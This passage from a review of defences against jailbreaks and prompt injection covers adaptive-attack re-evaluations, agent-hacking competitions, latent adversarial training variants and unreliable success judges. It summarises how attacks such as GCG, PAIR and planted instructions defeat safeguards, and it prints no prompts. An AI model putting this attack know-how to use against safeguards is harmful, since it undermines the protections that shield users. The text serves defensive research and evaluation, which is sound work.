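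In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defences, including circuit breakers, using adaptive attacks and large computing budgets. None was robust, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most developers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers usually test against old prompts or generic automated attacks, which are weaker for text than PGD is for images. Skilled people still often find jailbreaks that automated methods miss.

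They therefore also held an online competition in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. The more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none, so a developer who had used only that set would have concluded that the defences were perfect.

Other public competitions test complete commercial systems. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) paid people to find failures in AI agents, models that can use software tools. The UK's AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It covered 13 models from nine developers and 37 kinds of harmful behaviour, in two main waves over two weeks. Participants saw at once whether an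 attempt had worked. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person so that a model's reputation would not affect how many attacks it faced. They also removed duplicate attacks before scoring.

As in the 2018 image contest, the attackers could adapt to each model by querying it. Their changes did not have to be small, because any submission that caused the harmful behaviour counted. Such contests are a good test of a finished product against unseen attacks, but they are a poor way to compare training losses because the models also differ in size, data and safeguards.

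### Successors and measurement problems

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to make LAT more efficient by combining it with a method that trains only a small number of extra parameters. It advises against intervening in very late layers. Sheshadri and colleagues had included layer 30 of 32 in their jailbreak experiments, and a LAT variant, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), had done the same for two of its four models.

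*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises LAT for needing more than 150,000 training examples and sometimes making models much less useful. Its method trains models on general personality traits instead of harmful requests, and the paper reports similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a bound on robustness to embedding attacks and uses it to derive a new version of continuous adversarial training (CAT). In its tests on Mistral-7B, six jailbreak attacks succeeded 0.8 to 12.2 per cent of the time against the original CAT and 0.4 to 16.2 per cent of the time against the new version. Four of the six success rates were the same or higher with the new version, so any advantage it has on this model would have to be in the model's usefulness.

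Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on who or what judges the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the answers their automatic judge counted as harmful were not. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a different judge made the opposite error, passing harmful answers as safe. The paper on the 2025 variant of LAT compared several judges and found that keyword matching exaggerated the success of complex attacks, and that a widely used safety classifier became much less accurate when the model was under attack.

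### From latent perturbations to real attacks

The CAT and CAPO experiments are good evidence that robustness to continuous disturbances can carry over to text attacks. Although neither method used text attacks in training, CAT lowered GCG's success rate by up to 70 percentage points, and CAPO lowered it too. The CAPO loss without disturbances had almost no effect on that rate in the two models tested. The transfer was uneven, however, and PAIR still succeeded on more than three-quarters of requests against the Mistral model that resisted GCG and AutoDAN. LAT's clearest gains on unseen attacks were in image classification, and its jailbreak results come from combining it with embedding attacks.

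Nearly all of this evidence concerns attacks that existed before the defence. Xhonneux and colleagues tested one attack published as "adaptive", which never succeeded against their models, but they ran it with its standard commands and did not redesign it for CAT or CAPO. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that rely on training, but not LAT or CAT. The failure of circuit breakers does not prove that LAT and CAT would fail, because they train against an attacker and circuit breakers do not. But it does show that a low success rate for ready-made attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. For now, latent training is best seen as a way to make known kinds of jailbreak less successful. There is no reliable estimate of how it would fare against a determined attacker who had studied the defence.
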